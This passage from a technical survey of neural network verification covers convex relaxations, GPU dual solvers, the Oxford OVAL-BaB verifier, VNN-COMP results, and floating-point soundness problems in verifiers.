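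The inequality $h \le \tfrac12 x_2$ holds at all four corners of the square, so it holds everywhere on the square because $h$ is a convex function of the inputs. At $(1, 0)$ it forces $h$ to be 0, which removes the false point. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ it still allows values of $h$ up to 0.25. Together with $h \le \tfrac12 x_1$, it gives the tightest upper limit that a convex relaxation of this ReLU can have.

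For the general case, let $w_i$ be the weights and $b$ the bias. Write $p_i$ for the end of the range of $x_i$ at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest, and $q_i$ for the end at which it is largest. As in the big-M encoding, $\delta$ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. Anderson and colleagues then have one constraint for every subset $I$ of the inputs with nonzero weights:

$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i\bigl(x_i - p_i(1-\delta)\bigr) + \Bigl(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i q_i\Bigr)\delta.$$

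These inequalities are valid for both values of $\delta$. If $\delta = 0$, the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms $w_i(x_i - p_i)$, and $h$ is 0. If $\delta = 1$, the right-hand side is the weighted sum with every input outside $I$ replaced by its most favourable value, so it is at least $h$. The empty and full subsets give the two upper limits of the big-M encoding, and all the other subsets give new inequalities.

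A ReLU with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ of these constraints, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant. Each unit in the first layer of the Base network has 48 inputs, and therefore about 280 trillion constraints. An older formulation is equally tight and has few constraints, but it needs a separate copy of the inputs for every ReLU, so the number of variables grows with the product of neighbouring layers' sizes.

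No solver needs all the constraints at once. Given a candidate solution, it only needs the constraint that the solution violates most, which is the one with the smallest right-hand side. Each input adds either $w_i(x_i - p_i(1-\delta))$ to that side, if it belongs to $I$, or $w_i q_i \delta$, if it does not. These choices are independent, so the solver takes the smaller number for each input. An input belongs to $I$ exactly when

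$$w_i x_i < w_i\bigl(p_i(1-\delta) + q_i\delta\bigr).$$

This takes one comparison per input. For the false point in the example, with $\delta = \tfrac12$, the threshold is $\tfrac12$ for both inputs. Only $x_2 = 0$ is below it, so $I$ contains just the second input and the constraint is $h \le x_2 - \tfrac12\delta$. Adding this to the big-M limit $h \le \tfrac12\delta$ cancels $\delta$ and gives $h \le \tfrac12 x_2$.

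The triangle's error can be large. In the toy network, the input $(2, -2)$ makes both weighted sums zero, but the triangle allows each ReLU an output of 2. For a similar ReLU with more inputs, the error at such a corner grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

On 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier, Gurobi took an average of 174 seconds when violated constraints were added as needed, about seven times as fast as with the ordinary big-M encoding, which took 1,233 seconds. The older formulation took 890 seconds.

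Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues later wrote the same relaxation without $\delta$ (*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, 2020), which allowed them to build a propagation method, FastC2V. FastC2V proved more images robust than exact optimisation over the triangle relaxation did. But it uses only two of the upper limits per ReLU at a time, so its bound is not guaranteed to be tighter than the triangle's on a given problem.

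### Active Set: a few constraints at a time

The group presented its first solver for this relaxation in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (ICLR 2021). A longer article, *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* by De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), describes that solver and a second one.

Lagrangian Decomposition cannot be applied directly because it relies on solving each group's small problem with a formula, and the new constraints turn that problem into a linear program of exponential size. De Palma and colleagues therefore move every constraint except the individual variables' ranges into the objective, using Lagrange multipliers, so that the solver can again minimise over each variable separately.

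There are now exponentially many prices, but a price of zero has the same effect as leaving the constraint out, and the bound is valid either way. Active Set keeps prices for a few constraints and treats the rest as zero. It begins with the big-M constraints alone, and continues like this:

1. Set every hidden value and every $\delta$ to the end of its range that minimises the priced objective.
2. Measure how much this point violates each constraint that has a price. These violations form the supergradient.
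3. Raise or lower the prices accordingly with an Adam step, and reset any negative price to zero.
4. At fixed intervals, use the linear-time rule to find the constraint that each ReLU violates most, and give it a price too.

Suppose the ReLU in the example belongs to a network with output $\tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) - h$, whose true minimum is $-\tfrac12$. The table shows the best bound before and after adding one constraint.

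| Price of $h \le \tfrac12\delta$ | Price of $h \le x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac32\delta$ | Price of $h \le x_2 - \tfrac12\delta$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac34$ | $\tfrac14$ | not included | $-\tfrac34$ |
| $\tfrac12$ | 0 | $\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ |

With the dual variables in the first row, the solver sets $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The coefficients of $h$ and $\delta$ are both zero, so any allowed values tie, and the published rule picks the largest, $h = \tfrac12$ and $\delta = 1$. The linear-time rule then selects the constraint in the third column. Once that constraint has a dual variable, further steps can raise the bound to the true minimum, which no solver for the triangle relaxation could reach without splitting.

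An ordinary cutting-plane method finds the optimum before looking for a violated constraint. Active Set looks for violated constraints before reaching the optimum, because even with optimal dual variables, the point in step 1 may not be an optimal solution of the relaxation. In the tests that measured only bounds, it took 500 steps on the big-M constraints, then added two constraints per ReLU every 450 steps, up to seven.

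The new, supposedly tighter relaxation can also give a looser bound than Planet's if the verifier has good intermediate bounds on the weighted sum of a ReLU's inputs and leaves them out. The relaxation's constraints use the ranges of the individual inputs, which imply only the range that interval arithmetic gives for the sum. De Palma and colleagues add the better intermediate bounds through the big-M constraints.

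### Saddle Point: all the constraints, in little memory

Each constraint added to Active Set needs its own dual variable for every ReLU in a layer, and for each of the hundreds of subproblems in a batch. Memory therefore limits how tight its bounds can get. The second solver, Saddle Point, works with the whole exponentially large family of constraints but stores only four sums of dual variables per ReLU, because the objective depends on these variables only through those sums.

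To keep the sums up to date cheaply, Saddle Point uses a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm that adjusts the hidden values and the prices together. It first sets a cap on the total price of each ReLU's constraints. One iteration then runs as follows:

1. With the current prices, find the end of its range that each hidden value should move to.
2. With the current hidden values, find each ReLU's most violated constraint by the linear-time rule. Aim to put the whole capped price on that constraint, or no price at all if nothing is violated.
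3. Move the hidden values and the four sums a small part of the way towards these targets. The step shrinks as $1/(t+10)$ at iteration $t$.

For each ReLU, a target involves at most one of the exponentially many constraints, so updating the sums takes little work and the solver doesn't need to store which constraint it was. Evaluating the bound takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

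If the optimal values of the dual variables lie above their caps, Saddle Point cannot reach the optimum of the relaxation however long it runs. A binary search could find large enough caps, but it might need many complete runs, so De Palma and colleagues estimate them from the dual variables found during initialisation.

Both solvers also take longer per step than the older dual methods. Choosing a subset of inputs for each ReLU means masking some of its weights, and in a convolutional layer the mask differs at every position of the filter. Standard GPU routines require the filter to stay the same across positions, so the group had to write its own.

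### Tighter bounds in a twentieth of the time

De Palma and colleagues first tested the bounds without splitting, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with the same layers as the Wide network. They used 2,567 test images and perturbations of up to 5/255. For comparison, they ran Gurobi on four CPU cores, once with the Planet relaxation and once with one new constraint per ReLU. Adding more constraints would have taken too long because Gurobi would have had to re-solve the linear program each time.

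After 600 steps on a GPU, Active Set's bounds were tighter on average than those Gurobi computed with the new constraints, and they took about a twentieth of the time. Running Active Set two and four times as long tightened its bounds significantly. The GPU accounts for only part of the advantage over Gurobi, since Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on the same kind of CPU.

Even with no new constraints, the solver gave slightly better bounds on average than the proximal Lagrangian Decomposition solver in the same time. This was surprising because both solvers use the Planet relaxation. With 80 steps of Active Set, the bounds were much better, again in the same time.

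Saddle Point was seldom worth using for short runs, but it caught up as runs got longer. When started from a few steps of Active Set, it gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

### Fewer subproblems, at a price

The next experiment ran BaBSR with the bounds on 100 OVAL properties per network, with a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts.

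| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver, Planet relaxation | 884 s; 82,699; 22% | 568 s; 43,752; 13% | 281 s; 10,763; 5% |
| Active Set with no new constraints | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s; 9,472; 7% | 170 s; 1,873; 3% | 227 s; 2,302; 2% |
| Gurobi, one new constraint per ReLU where needed | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |

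Active Set took roughly four to seven times as long as the proximal solver on each subproblem, but it needed 5 to 23 times fewer subproblems. The average time fell by 52% on Base, 70% on Wide and 19% on Deep. Gurobi needed even fewer subproblems but was slower than the proximal solver on all three networks, so tight bounds save time only if the solver computes them quickly. Gurobi's own integer-programming search, with the new constraints added, did much worse, timing out on 64% to 91% of the properties.

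ERAN timed out less often than Active Set on Base (5% for ERAN) and Deep (0%), but more often on Wide (9%). ERAN's results came from the 2020 competition, which used a different machine, so its times are hard to compare with Active Set's.

The test favored tighter bounds, because every property was true and Lu and Kumar had tuned the difficulty to BaBSR with the Planet relaxation. The extra work per subproblem would help less on properties that are easy for that relaxation.

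Running Active Set for more steps did not reliably reduce the average time. With 600 steps, the average fell to 360 seconds on Base and 148 on Deep, but rose to 181 on Wide. With 1,650 steps, the averages were 463, 286 and 251 seconds, longer than with 100 steps on every network. The best Saddle Point setting took 382 seconds on Base, close to Active Set, but over 400 on both Deep and Wide.

Better branching also reduces the search. In the group's FSB experiment, which used the looser relaxation, FSB was somewhat slower than Active Set on Base and Wide but about seven times as fast on Deep. The FSB and Active Set results come from separate experiments, but the BaBSR baselines in the two differ by at most about 20%, so a rough comparison is fair. A verifier could combine FSB with tighter bounds.

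### Cheap bounds first

Whether a property needs tight bounds is not known in advance, so the group uses stratified bounding, which starts with the faster solver and switches to the slower one only for subproblems that look hard.

To decide, the verifier runs both solvers once on the original problem and records the difference $g$ between their bounds. During the search it also keeps a moving average $m$ of how much a split raises the bound. If a parent subproblem has the bound $L < 0$, the search below it should need about $-L/m$ further levels with cheap bounds, and $-(L+g)/m$ with tight ones. The estimated numbers of subproblems are then

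$$2^{-L/m + 1} - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{-(L+g)/m + 1} - 1.$$

The verifier switches to the tight solver if the ratio of these numbers is larger than the ratio of the solvers' running times. Suppose $L = -3$ and $g = 1$, and the tight solver takes five times as long. If a split raises the bound by 0.5, the estimates are 127 and 31 subproblems, a ratio of about 4, and the verifier stays with the faster solver. If a split raises the bound by 0.25, the estimates are 8,191 and 511, a ratio of 16, and the verifier uses the tight solver for that subproblem and all those below it.

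The estimate assumes that each split helps equally and that the tight solver's advantage stays the same throughout the search. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Stratification also brought only modest gains, cutting the average time of the 100-step version by 2% on Base, 4% on Wide and 12% on Deep.

The 1,650-step version needed more subproblems than the 600-step version on all three networks, although its bounds are tighter. The selection rule may also explain this result. It selects a slower solver only when the expected saving is larger, so the verifier probably used the 1,650-step version on fewer subproblems.

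### Several ReLUs at once

Even Anderson's relaxation describes one ReLU at a time, so it allows the twin ReLUs in the TwinStream networks to have different outputs. A joint relaxation of each pair would include the constraint that their outputs are equal.

Such multi-neuron relaxations are tighter but take more computation, because the convex hull of a group gets harder to compute with every ReLU added to it. Earlier work computed exact hulls for small groups and combined the results. *PRIMA* (2021) replaces the exact hulls with fast approximations, which lets it handle up to a hundred times as many groups, and it also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling units. For single neurons, *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) offers a compromise between the big-M encoding and Anderson's. It divides each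 ReLU's inputs into a few groups and treats each group as one variable. Using more input groups gives a tighter but larger formulation.

Multi-neuron relaxations do not, in general, make splitting unnecessary. For functions of a single input, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that a one-layer network can represent any piecewise-linear function in such a way that a multi-neuron relaxation is exact. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations, like single-neuron ones, face a convex barrier. They can overcome it if specially designed ReLUs are added to the network or if the input region is divided into convex pieces. Dividing the region is a form of branching, but multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

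Later GPU verifiers adopted both ideas, with cutting planes in α,β-CROWN and multi-neuron constraints in MN-BaB. For CPU verifiers, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tries to get most of the benefit from very few constraints. It selects only two or three units in one layer, using a score adapted from a branching rule, because such a rule already looks for the units where the relaxation loses the most precision. A joint constraint on those units may recover that precision without a split.

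The method forms a handful of constraints on sums and differences of the chosen units' outputs. It tightens each constraint by trying every combination of the units' states and keeping the loosest limit, which holds for every combination. Linear programs then use the new constraints to improve the intermediate bounds. The method does all this before the first split, because repeating it for every subproblem would take too long.

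Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for small digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. They compared it with Marabou's usual propagation bounds (DeepPoly) and with a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all units.

| Activations and size | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly | With a few joint constraints | With nearly all |
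|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The total rose by 49%, but two thirds of the extra queries came from one network, the leaky ReLU classifier with eight layers. Shmuel and Katz also report a 17% shorter average time, but this is weak evidence of a speedup because each average covers only the queries that method solved.

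It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the joint constraints. Unlike the DeepPoly version, the new version solves linear programs to tighten the intermediate bounds, so linear programs alone might have produced some of the improvement. The version with nearly all constraints is Shmuel and Katz's own, so its poor results on most of the networks do not show that *PRIMA* would have failed too.

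On dozens of easy queries, ordinary Marabou finished sooner, just as bounds that were quick to compute were enough for the easier OVAL properties. But on the bilinear and softmax network, the version with nearly all constraints solved all 36 queries, seven more than the selective version, at an average of 6,485 seconds each.

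## How fast and how reliable was the group's complete GPU verifier?

By 2021 the group had a fast dual solver and a better branching rule, FSB, and could run both on a graphics processor. De Palma and colleagues combined them with several smaller changes in a complete verifier called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound). The group entered the public version of this work, OVAL-BaB, in that year's competition of neural network verifiers.

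### One round of the search

BaDNB processes subproblems in batches, so that the GPU always has enough to do. One round goes like this:

1. Take the $B$ subproblems with the lowest lower bounds off the list.
2. Use FSB to choose a ReLU for each, and split it. This gives $2B$ children.
3. Give each child its parent's Lagrange multipliers, and run the proximal solver on all the children at once to raise their lower bounds.
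4. Run the network on the last input that the solver visited for each child. If the canonical output is negative there, the property is false.
5. Discard the children with positive lower bounds and put the rest on the list.

In the experiments $B$ ranged from 100 to 1,600. The original problem has no parent, so its multipliers come from CROWN.

BaBSR had updated the intermediate bounds after every split. On the Base network, a split in the first layer can affect 1,124 units in the later layers, so each child can need 2,248 new bounds. Once the output bound no longer needed a linear program, this updating took up much of the remaining time. BaDNB therefore computes the intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, and uses the better bounds from CROWN and Wong–Kolter in each layer. Planet had also built its relaxation only once, and the group had counted that against it in earlier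 experiments. But those experiments ran small networks on a single processor core, where each extra subproblem took far longer.

BaDNB also varies the number of solver steps. Each further step raises the bound by less than the one before, but splits also achieve less deeper in the tree, so at some point a longer run becomes the better use of time. The verifier compares the two settings on a test subproblem, the first one it meets at depth 4. It switches to the longer run when

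$$\text{recent gain per split} \;<\; \text{extra gain from the longer run} \times \frac{\text{time of the shorter run}}{\text{time of the longer run}}.$$

If the longer run takes twice as long and raises the test bound by 0.4, the verifier switches once its splits have been raising the bound by less than 0.2 on average.

### What each change saved

The table below starts from BaBSR and changes one component per row. It gives average times for the same 100 OVAL properties per network, counting each timeout as one hour.

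| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi on six CPU cores | 1,352 s | 1,237 s | 783 s |
| with the proximal solver on a GPU | 809 s | 499 s | 207 s |
| and FSB | 527 s | 246 s | 31 s |
| and intermediate bounds from CROWN | 385 s | 248 s | 18 s |
| and those bounds computed only once | 329 s | 230 s | 11 s |
| and an adaptive number of steps (BaDNB) | 309 s | 166 s | 10.5 s |

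FSB helped most on Deep, as it did in the group's separate test of branching rules. On Base, the new solver, FSB and the better intermediate bounds helped about equally. Since every row builds on the one above, the table doesn't show how much FSB would have saved if the intermediate bounds had been added first.

Computing the intermediate bounds only once nearly tripled the number of subproblems on Wide, from 15,750 to 43,953, but cut the running time by 7%. On Deep, it increased the number of subproblems by only 9% and cut the running time by 36%.

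Two statements in the paper are a little more favourable than its numbers. De Palma and colleagues write that the CROWN bounds reduced verification time on all three networks, but on Wide the average rose slightly, from 246 to 248 seconds. They also credit the adaptive number of steps with a 40% reduction on Wide. The time fell from 230 to 166 seconds, which is a 28% reduction. (The version without this feature takes about 40% longer, which is probably where the figure comes from.)

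On Base, BaDNB takes about 8 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 193 for BaBSR with Gurobi, but needs about five and a half times as many subproblems. On Deep, it needs fewer than half as many as BaBSR with Gurobi because it makes better splits, even though its bounds are looser.

### Faster than what?

De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2020 competition. Both were trained with COLT, Balunovic and Vechev's method for training robust networks. They have 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, and the perturbation sizes are 2/255 and 8/255. The smaller network has 82 properties and the larger has 56. Each property requires the correct label to score higher than all nine others.

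The baselines were MIP, which gives the whole problem to Gurobi as an integer program, and three verifiers from other groups: ERAN, nnenum and VeriNet. nnenum enumerates the linear pieces of the network, using fast bounds and linear programs to skip as many as it can. VeriNet is a branch-and-bound verifier descended from Neurify. Each cell shows the average time and the share of runs that timed out.

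| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | COLT, 2/255 | COLT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s; 7% | 166 s; 4% | 10.5 s; 0% | 211 s; 5% | 667 s; 14% |
| MIP | 2,582 s; 57% | 1,703 s; 38% | 1,831 s; 25% | 1,353 s; 26% | 1,611 s; 38% |
| ERAN | 806 s; 5% | 632 s; 9% | 546 s; 0% | 1,137 s; 28% | 1,542 s; 41% |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 1,081 s; 29% | 1,431 s; 39% |
| VeriNet | – | – | – | 846 s; 23% | 1,225 s; 34% |

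According to the abstract, BaDNB cut average verification times "by factors up to 50". The experiments section doesn't identify the source of this figure, but it roughly matches the result on the Deep network, where ERAN averaged 546 seconds and BaDNB averaged 10.5, a factor of 52. Both verifiers solved every property on that network. On the other four networks, BaDNB was between 2.3 and 5.4 times as fast as ERAN. On one of these, Base, ERAN was slower on average but left fewer properties unsolved than BaDNB.

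The results for ERAN, nnenum and VeriNet came from the 2020 competition and were obtained on other machines. For the OVAL properties, ERAN ran on 14 processor cores, while BaDNB ran on a GPU.

The COLT comparison has a more serious problem. The competition stopped the three outside tools after five minutes, but De Palma and colleagues counted each of their timeouts as a full hour, to match the limit for the other methods. VeriNet timed out on 19 of the 82 properties for the smaller network, and these timeouts account for 834 seconds of its 846-second average. If it had solved all 19 just after five minutes, its average would have been about 81 seconds, well below BaDNB's 211. That is unlikely, since properties still unsolved after five minutes often take much longer, but it is consistent with the averages.

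MIP had the full hour on these two networks and timed out on 21 properties of each, while BaDNB timed out on 4 and 8. BaBSR with the proximal solver timed out on 18 and 19, with the same time limit and the same kind of GPU as BaDNB. The comparison between BaBSR and BaDNB is the clearest evidence that the design of the search, and not just the hardware, matters on larger networks.

### The public code

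OVAL-BaB is written in PyTorch. According to OVAL, it includes almost every bounding method that the group developed or used for comparison: interval arithmetic, Wong–Kolter, CROWN, Lagrangian Decomposition, the earlier dual by Dvijotham and colleagues, Active Set, Saddle Point and several Gurobi versions. It also includes β-CROWN, a solver from the team behind α,β-CROWN. Users can combine a fast method with a tight one by stratification, and can choose between input splitting, BaBSR's rule and FSB for branching.

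The verifier searches for counterexamples more actively than BaDNB did. Its code uses MI-FGSM, an adversarial attack that repeatedly moves the input according to the signs of a running average of gradients. The group adapted the attack to lower the canonical output directly, so it works for any property in canonical form, not only robustness.

The program reads networks in ONNX, a standard file format, and properties in the matching format VNN-LIB. The network must be a plain chain of linear or convolutional layers with ReLUs between them. The competition version also handled max-pooling and average pooling. Neither version supports sigmoid activations or residual connections, which let a layer's output bypass later layers. The group had, however, worked out the theory of Lagrangian Decomposition for sigmoids.

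The project seems to be finished, though the documentation does not state whether anyone still maintains the code. The code requires Python 3.7, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2023. Its competition scripts are for 2021, and the documentation's list of publications ends that year. Others can still use the code to reproduce the papers.

### How VNN-COMP works

The organisers of VNN-COMP did not rank the tools in 2020 because the field was so young. An Oxford team took part, but nobody can rank its results fairly because teams measured their own tools on machines with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory (*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*).

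In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on Amazon's cloud. Each team chose between a machine with 48 virtual processors and one with 8 plus a GPU, both costing about three dollars an hour. Each team could propose one benchmark, a set of related problems with a total time limit of six hours. Teams could use example problems to tune their tools to each benchmark, but the organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script that generated new problems for the final run.

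Bak and colleagues give the scoring rules for each problem:

- A correct answer earns 10 points. If the property is false and random tests or a simple attack already find a counterexample, it earns only 1.
- A wrong answer loses 100 points.
- The fastest tool gets 2 extra points and the second fastest gets 1. Times below one second all count as one second, and differences of up to 0.2 seconds count as ties.

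On one ACAS Xu property, nnenum finished in 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points, Venus took 10.5 seconds and earned 11, and OVAL took 62.5 seconds and earned 10. Guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 10 in 11 guesses are right.

The organisers then add up each tool's points on a benchmark and express the sum as a percentage of the best tool's total. A tool's final score is the sum of these percentages across all benchmarks. A tool that can't read a benchmark's networks therefore loses up to 100 points, as much as it could lose by failing every problem there.

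The organisers also subtract each tool's start-up time, because loading the software and acquiring a GPU can take longer than an easy proof.

### OVAL's results in 2021

The Oxford entry, by De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and Kumar, used FSB for branching, MI-FGSM to find counterexamples, and β-CROWN and Active Set for bounds. It relied on β-CROWN, a rival team's solver, for most subproblems, so its results don't measure how well Lagrangian Decomposition performs.

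The next table compares it with the winner, α,β-CROWN. Each pair of numbers gives the properties proved and the counterexamples found.

| Benchmark | OVAL | α,β-CROWN | OVAL's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 138; 47 | 138; 47 | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 residual networks | not entered | 58; 0 | – | 100% |
| ERAN (half with sigmoids) | 21; 0 | 60; 1 | 36.9% | 100% |
| Marabou CIFAR-10 | 0; 53 | 1; 52 | 97.8% | 100% |
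| Fully connected digit classifiers | 37; 21 | 49; 21 | 87.6% | 100% |
| Database indexing | 56; 4 | 70; 5 | 67.1% | 100% |
| OVAL21 | 12; 2 | 12; 2 | 100% | 89.0% |
| Pooling networks | 51; 7 | 53; 7 | 98.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 from 2020 (unscored) | 146; 41 | 148; 42 | 100% | 90.4% |

α,β-CROWN scored 780, VeriNet 705, ERAN 643 and OVAL 582. ERAN's score depended on how the organisers measured its start-up time, which was 3.7 seconds without the GPU and 7.1 with it. When they subtracted the same amount from every run, ERAN fell to 581, just behind OVAL. They gave both teams third place, out of twelve.

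OVAL finished 198 points behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly because it did not support some of the networks. The residual networks account for 100 points of the gap and the benchmark with sigmoids for another 63, although some of those 63 may reflect weaker results on that benchmark's ReLU network. On the networks it supported, OVAL was usually close to the winner and sometimes faster. In the unscored CIFAR-10 benchmark, which included the two COLT networks, OVAL was fastest or tied for fastest on 174 problems, compared with 43 for α,β-CROWN.

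OVAL's clearer defeats were on the digit classifiers and the database networks, because it supported both and still proved 12 and 14 fewer properties, respectively, than α,β-CROWN. It found 175 counterexamples across all the benchmarks, close to the 177 that the best tools found.

VeriNet placed second in 2021 and was the only one of the top four verifiers to run on the CPU-focused machine, which makes it harder to claim that GPUs were decisive that year.

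These results are better evidence about the group's code than its own papers, because other people ran the code, mostly on problems from other teams. However, the program they tested had been tuned. The organisers also sent every team its results for review and sometimes repeated a run that did not match what the team expected.

The Oxford team did not enter in 2022, and the competition has continued without it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an event that uses the same file formats, and the organisers still run all the tools on Amazon's cloud.

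### Can a "verified" verdict be wrong?

OVAL gave 636 verdicts in 2021, and the organisers counted none of them as a mismatch. The other three leading tools also had no mismatches. Marabou had 26, Debona 14, NNV 12, NV.jl 5 and Venus 1.

However, the organisers had no independent list of right answers. In the results for each benchmark, they counted a verdict as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others. If only two tools had answered and disagreed, they did not count the problem. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the dissenting tool may have been right.

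From 2022, a tool that reported a property as false without giving a valid counterexample lost 100 points. A wrong "verified" verdict is much harder to catch, because someone has to find the counterexample that the verifier missed. No tool found a counterexample on the 2021 residual networks, so a program that printed "verified" for all 72 problems would have earned at least 720 points there, more than the 623 that α,β-CROWN earned by analysing the networks.

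Ordinary programming errors are one source of wrong verdicts. Rounding is another, and it affects programs that are otherwise correct. A GPU typically computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Take this network with one input between 0.75 and 1:

$$a = \max(x + 2^{24},\, 0), \qquad b = \max(a - 2^{24},\, 0), \qquad y = b - 0.5.$$

With real numbers, $b = x$, so $y$ is at least 0.25 and the property $y > 0$ holds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so $x + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Then $b = 0$ and $y = -0.5$ for every input in the region. A verifier could therefore correctly prove the property for real numbers even though the program that runs the network always violates it.

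An attacker could build a network with such weights, though nobody trains one to have them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed architectures and weights that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They also attacked a complete verifier on an ordinary pretrained network, using an efficient search for inputs that disprove the verifier's robustness claims. The second attack is more worrying for everyday use because it requires no tampering with the network.

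Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculation. If a subproblem's true lower bound is slightly below zero and rounding lifts it above, the verifier may discard the subproblem that contains the counterexample. BaDNB examined an average of 38,497 subproblems per property on Base, and one wrong discard can be enough to make it report a false property as true. The risk is smaller for properties that hold by a wide margin, but benchmarks like OVAL21 choose perturbation sizes near the point where a property stops being true.

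### Rounding safely and checking proofs

One remedy is to round every calculation in the safe direction, so that a computed lower bound never exceeds the true one. In 2021 ERAN was the only tool in the competition that did this, and its guarantee did not cover the external linear-programming solver. It used 64-bit numbers, which can be 16 times slower than 32-bit ones on some GPUs, and needed four times as many operations, so safe rounding could make it up to 64 times slower. OVAL and α,β-CROWN could use either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but did not round safely. Using 64-bit numbers makes errors smaller and rarer but does not rule them out. In their review of the competition's first three years, the organisers conclude that few or none of the tools were sound in floating point, and suggest a benchmark to expose the problem.

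Even a more precise verifier can analyze the wrong network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers bound the full-precision network, while people use a rounded one. A floating-point sum depends on the number of digits and on the order in which the computer adds the terms, so the same weights can give different outputs on two machines. A proof would have to cover the machine that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for another family of certificates.

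Tools made for checking software can also verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several of these on 912 problems, with 900 seconds for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong, with the errors concentrated in a few tools. About 17% of one tool's verdicts were false assurances that the code was safe. So although software verifiers check the code that actually runs, they are not yet reliable enough to check the branch-and-bound tools' results.

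In their review, the organisers also suggest asking each tool for a proof that a separate program can check. Dual solvers suit this well, although OVAL's documentation mentions no such feature. Any Lagrange multipliers give a valid bound, so rounding errors in the search for them don't affect its validity. A verifier could save its tree of splits and the final multipliers for each subproblem it discarded. The checker would recompute one bound per discarded subproblem, slowly and with safe rounding, and confirm that each bound is positive and that the subproblems cover the whole region. It would also have to check the intermediate bounds, but only once for BaDNB, because every subproblem shares them.

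The file for one property of one photograph could hold about 60 million numbers, because a search of average size on Base ends with roughly 19,000 discarded subproblems, each with up to 3,172 multipliers. The checker would certify the network as a function of real numbers. It would therefore accept a proof about the network with $2^{24}$ in its weights unless it also modelled the rounding in the program that runs the network.

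## What did later GPU verifiers take from this work, and what did they add?

The most successful GPU verifier, α,β-CROWN, came from researchers who had already worked on verification. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh had co-written the CROWN paper, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana had built ReluVal and Neurify, and Zico Kolter had co-written the paper behind the Wong–Kolter bound. They used their own bounds but took their branching rules and main test problems from Oxford. The two teams worked on GPU verifiers at the same time, so they developed some of the same ideas independently.

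### Optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete*, the first of the α,β-CROWN papers, keeps BaBSR's search and branching rule but replaces its linear programs with propagation bounds. The paper presents its algorithm as a modified version of Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound, with every step that differs marked in colour.

For an unstable ReLU with input $\hat{x}$ and output $x$, the inequality $x \ge \alpha \hat{x}$ holds for every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bounds, a method now known as α-CROWN.

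A small change to the toy network shows the benefit. Keep its two ReLUs, write $s = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between $-4$ and $4$, and let the output be $y = 2a + b$. The true minimum is 0. Suppose the property is $y > -1$. The two lower lines are $a \ge \alpha_a s$ and $b \ge -\alpha_b s$, so

$$y \;\ge\; (2\alpha_a - \alpha_b)\, s.$$

CROWN sets both slopes to 1 and gets $y \ge s$, where $s$ can be as low as $-4$. Setting $\alpha_a = \tfrac12$ and $\alpha_b = 1$ instead gives a lower bound of 0, which proves the property without splitting.

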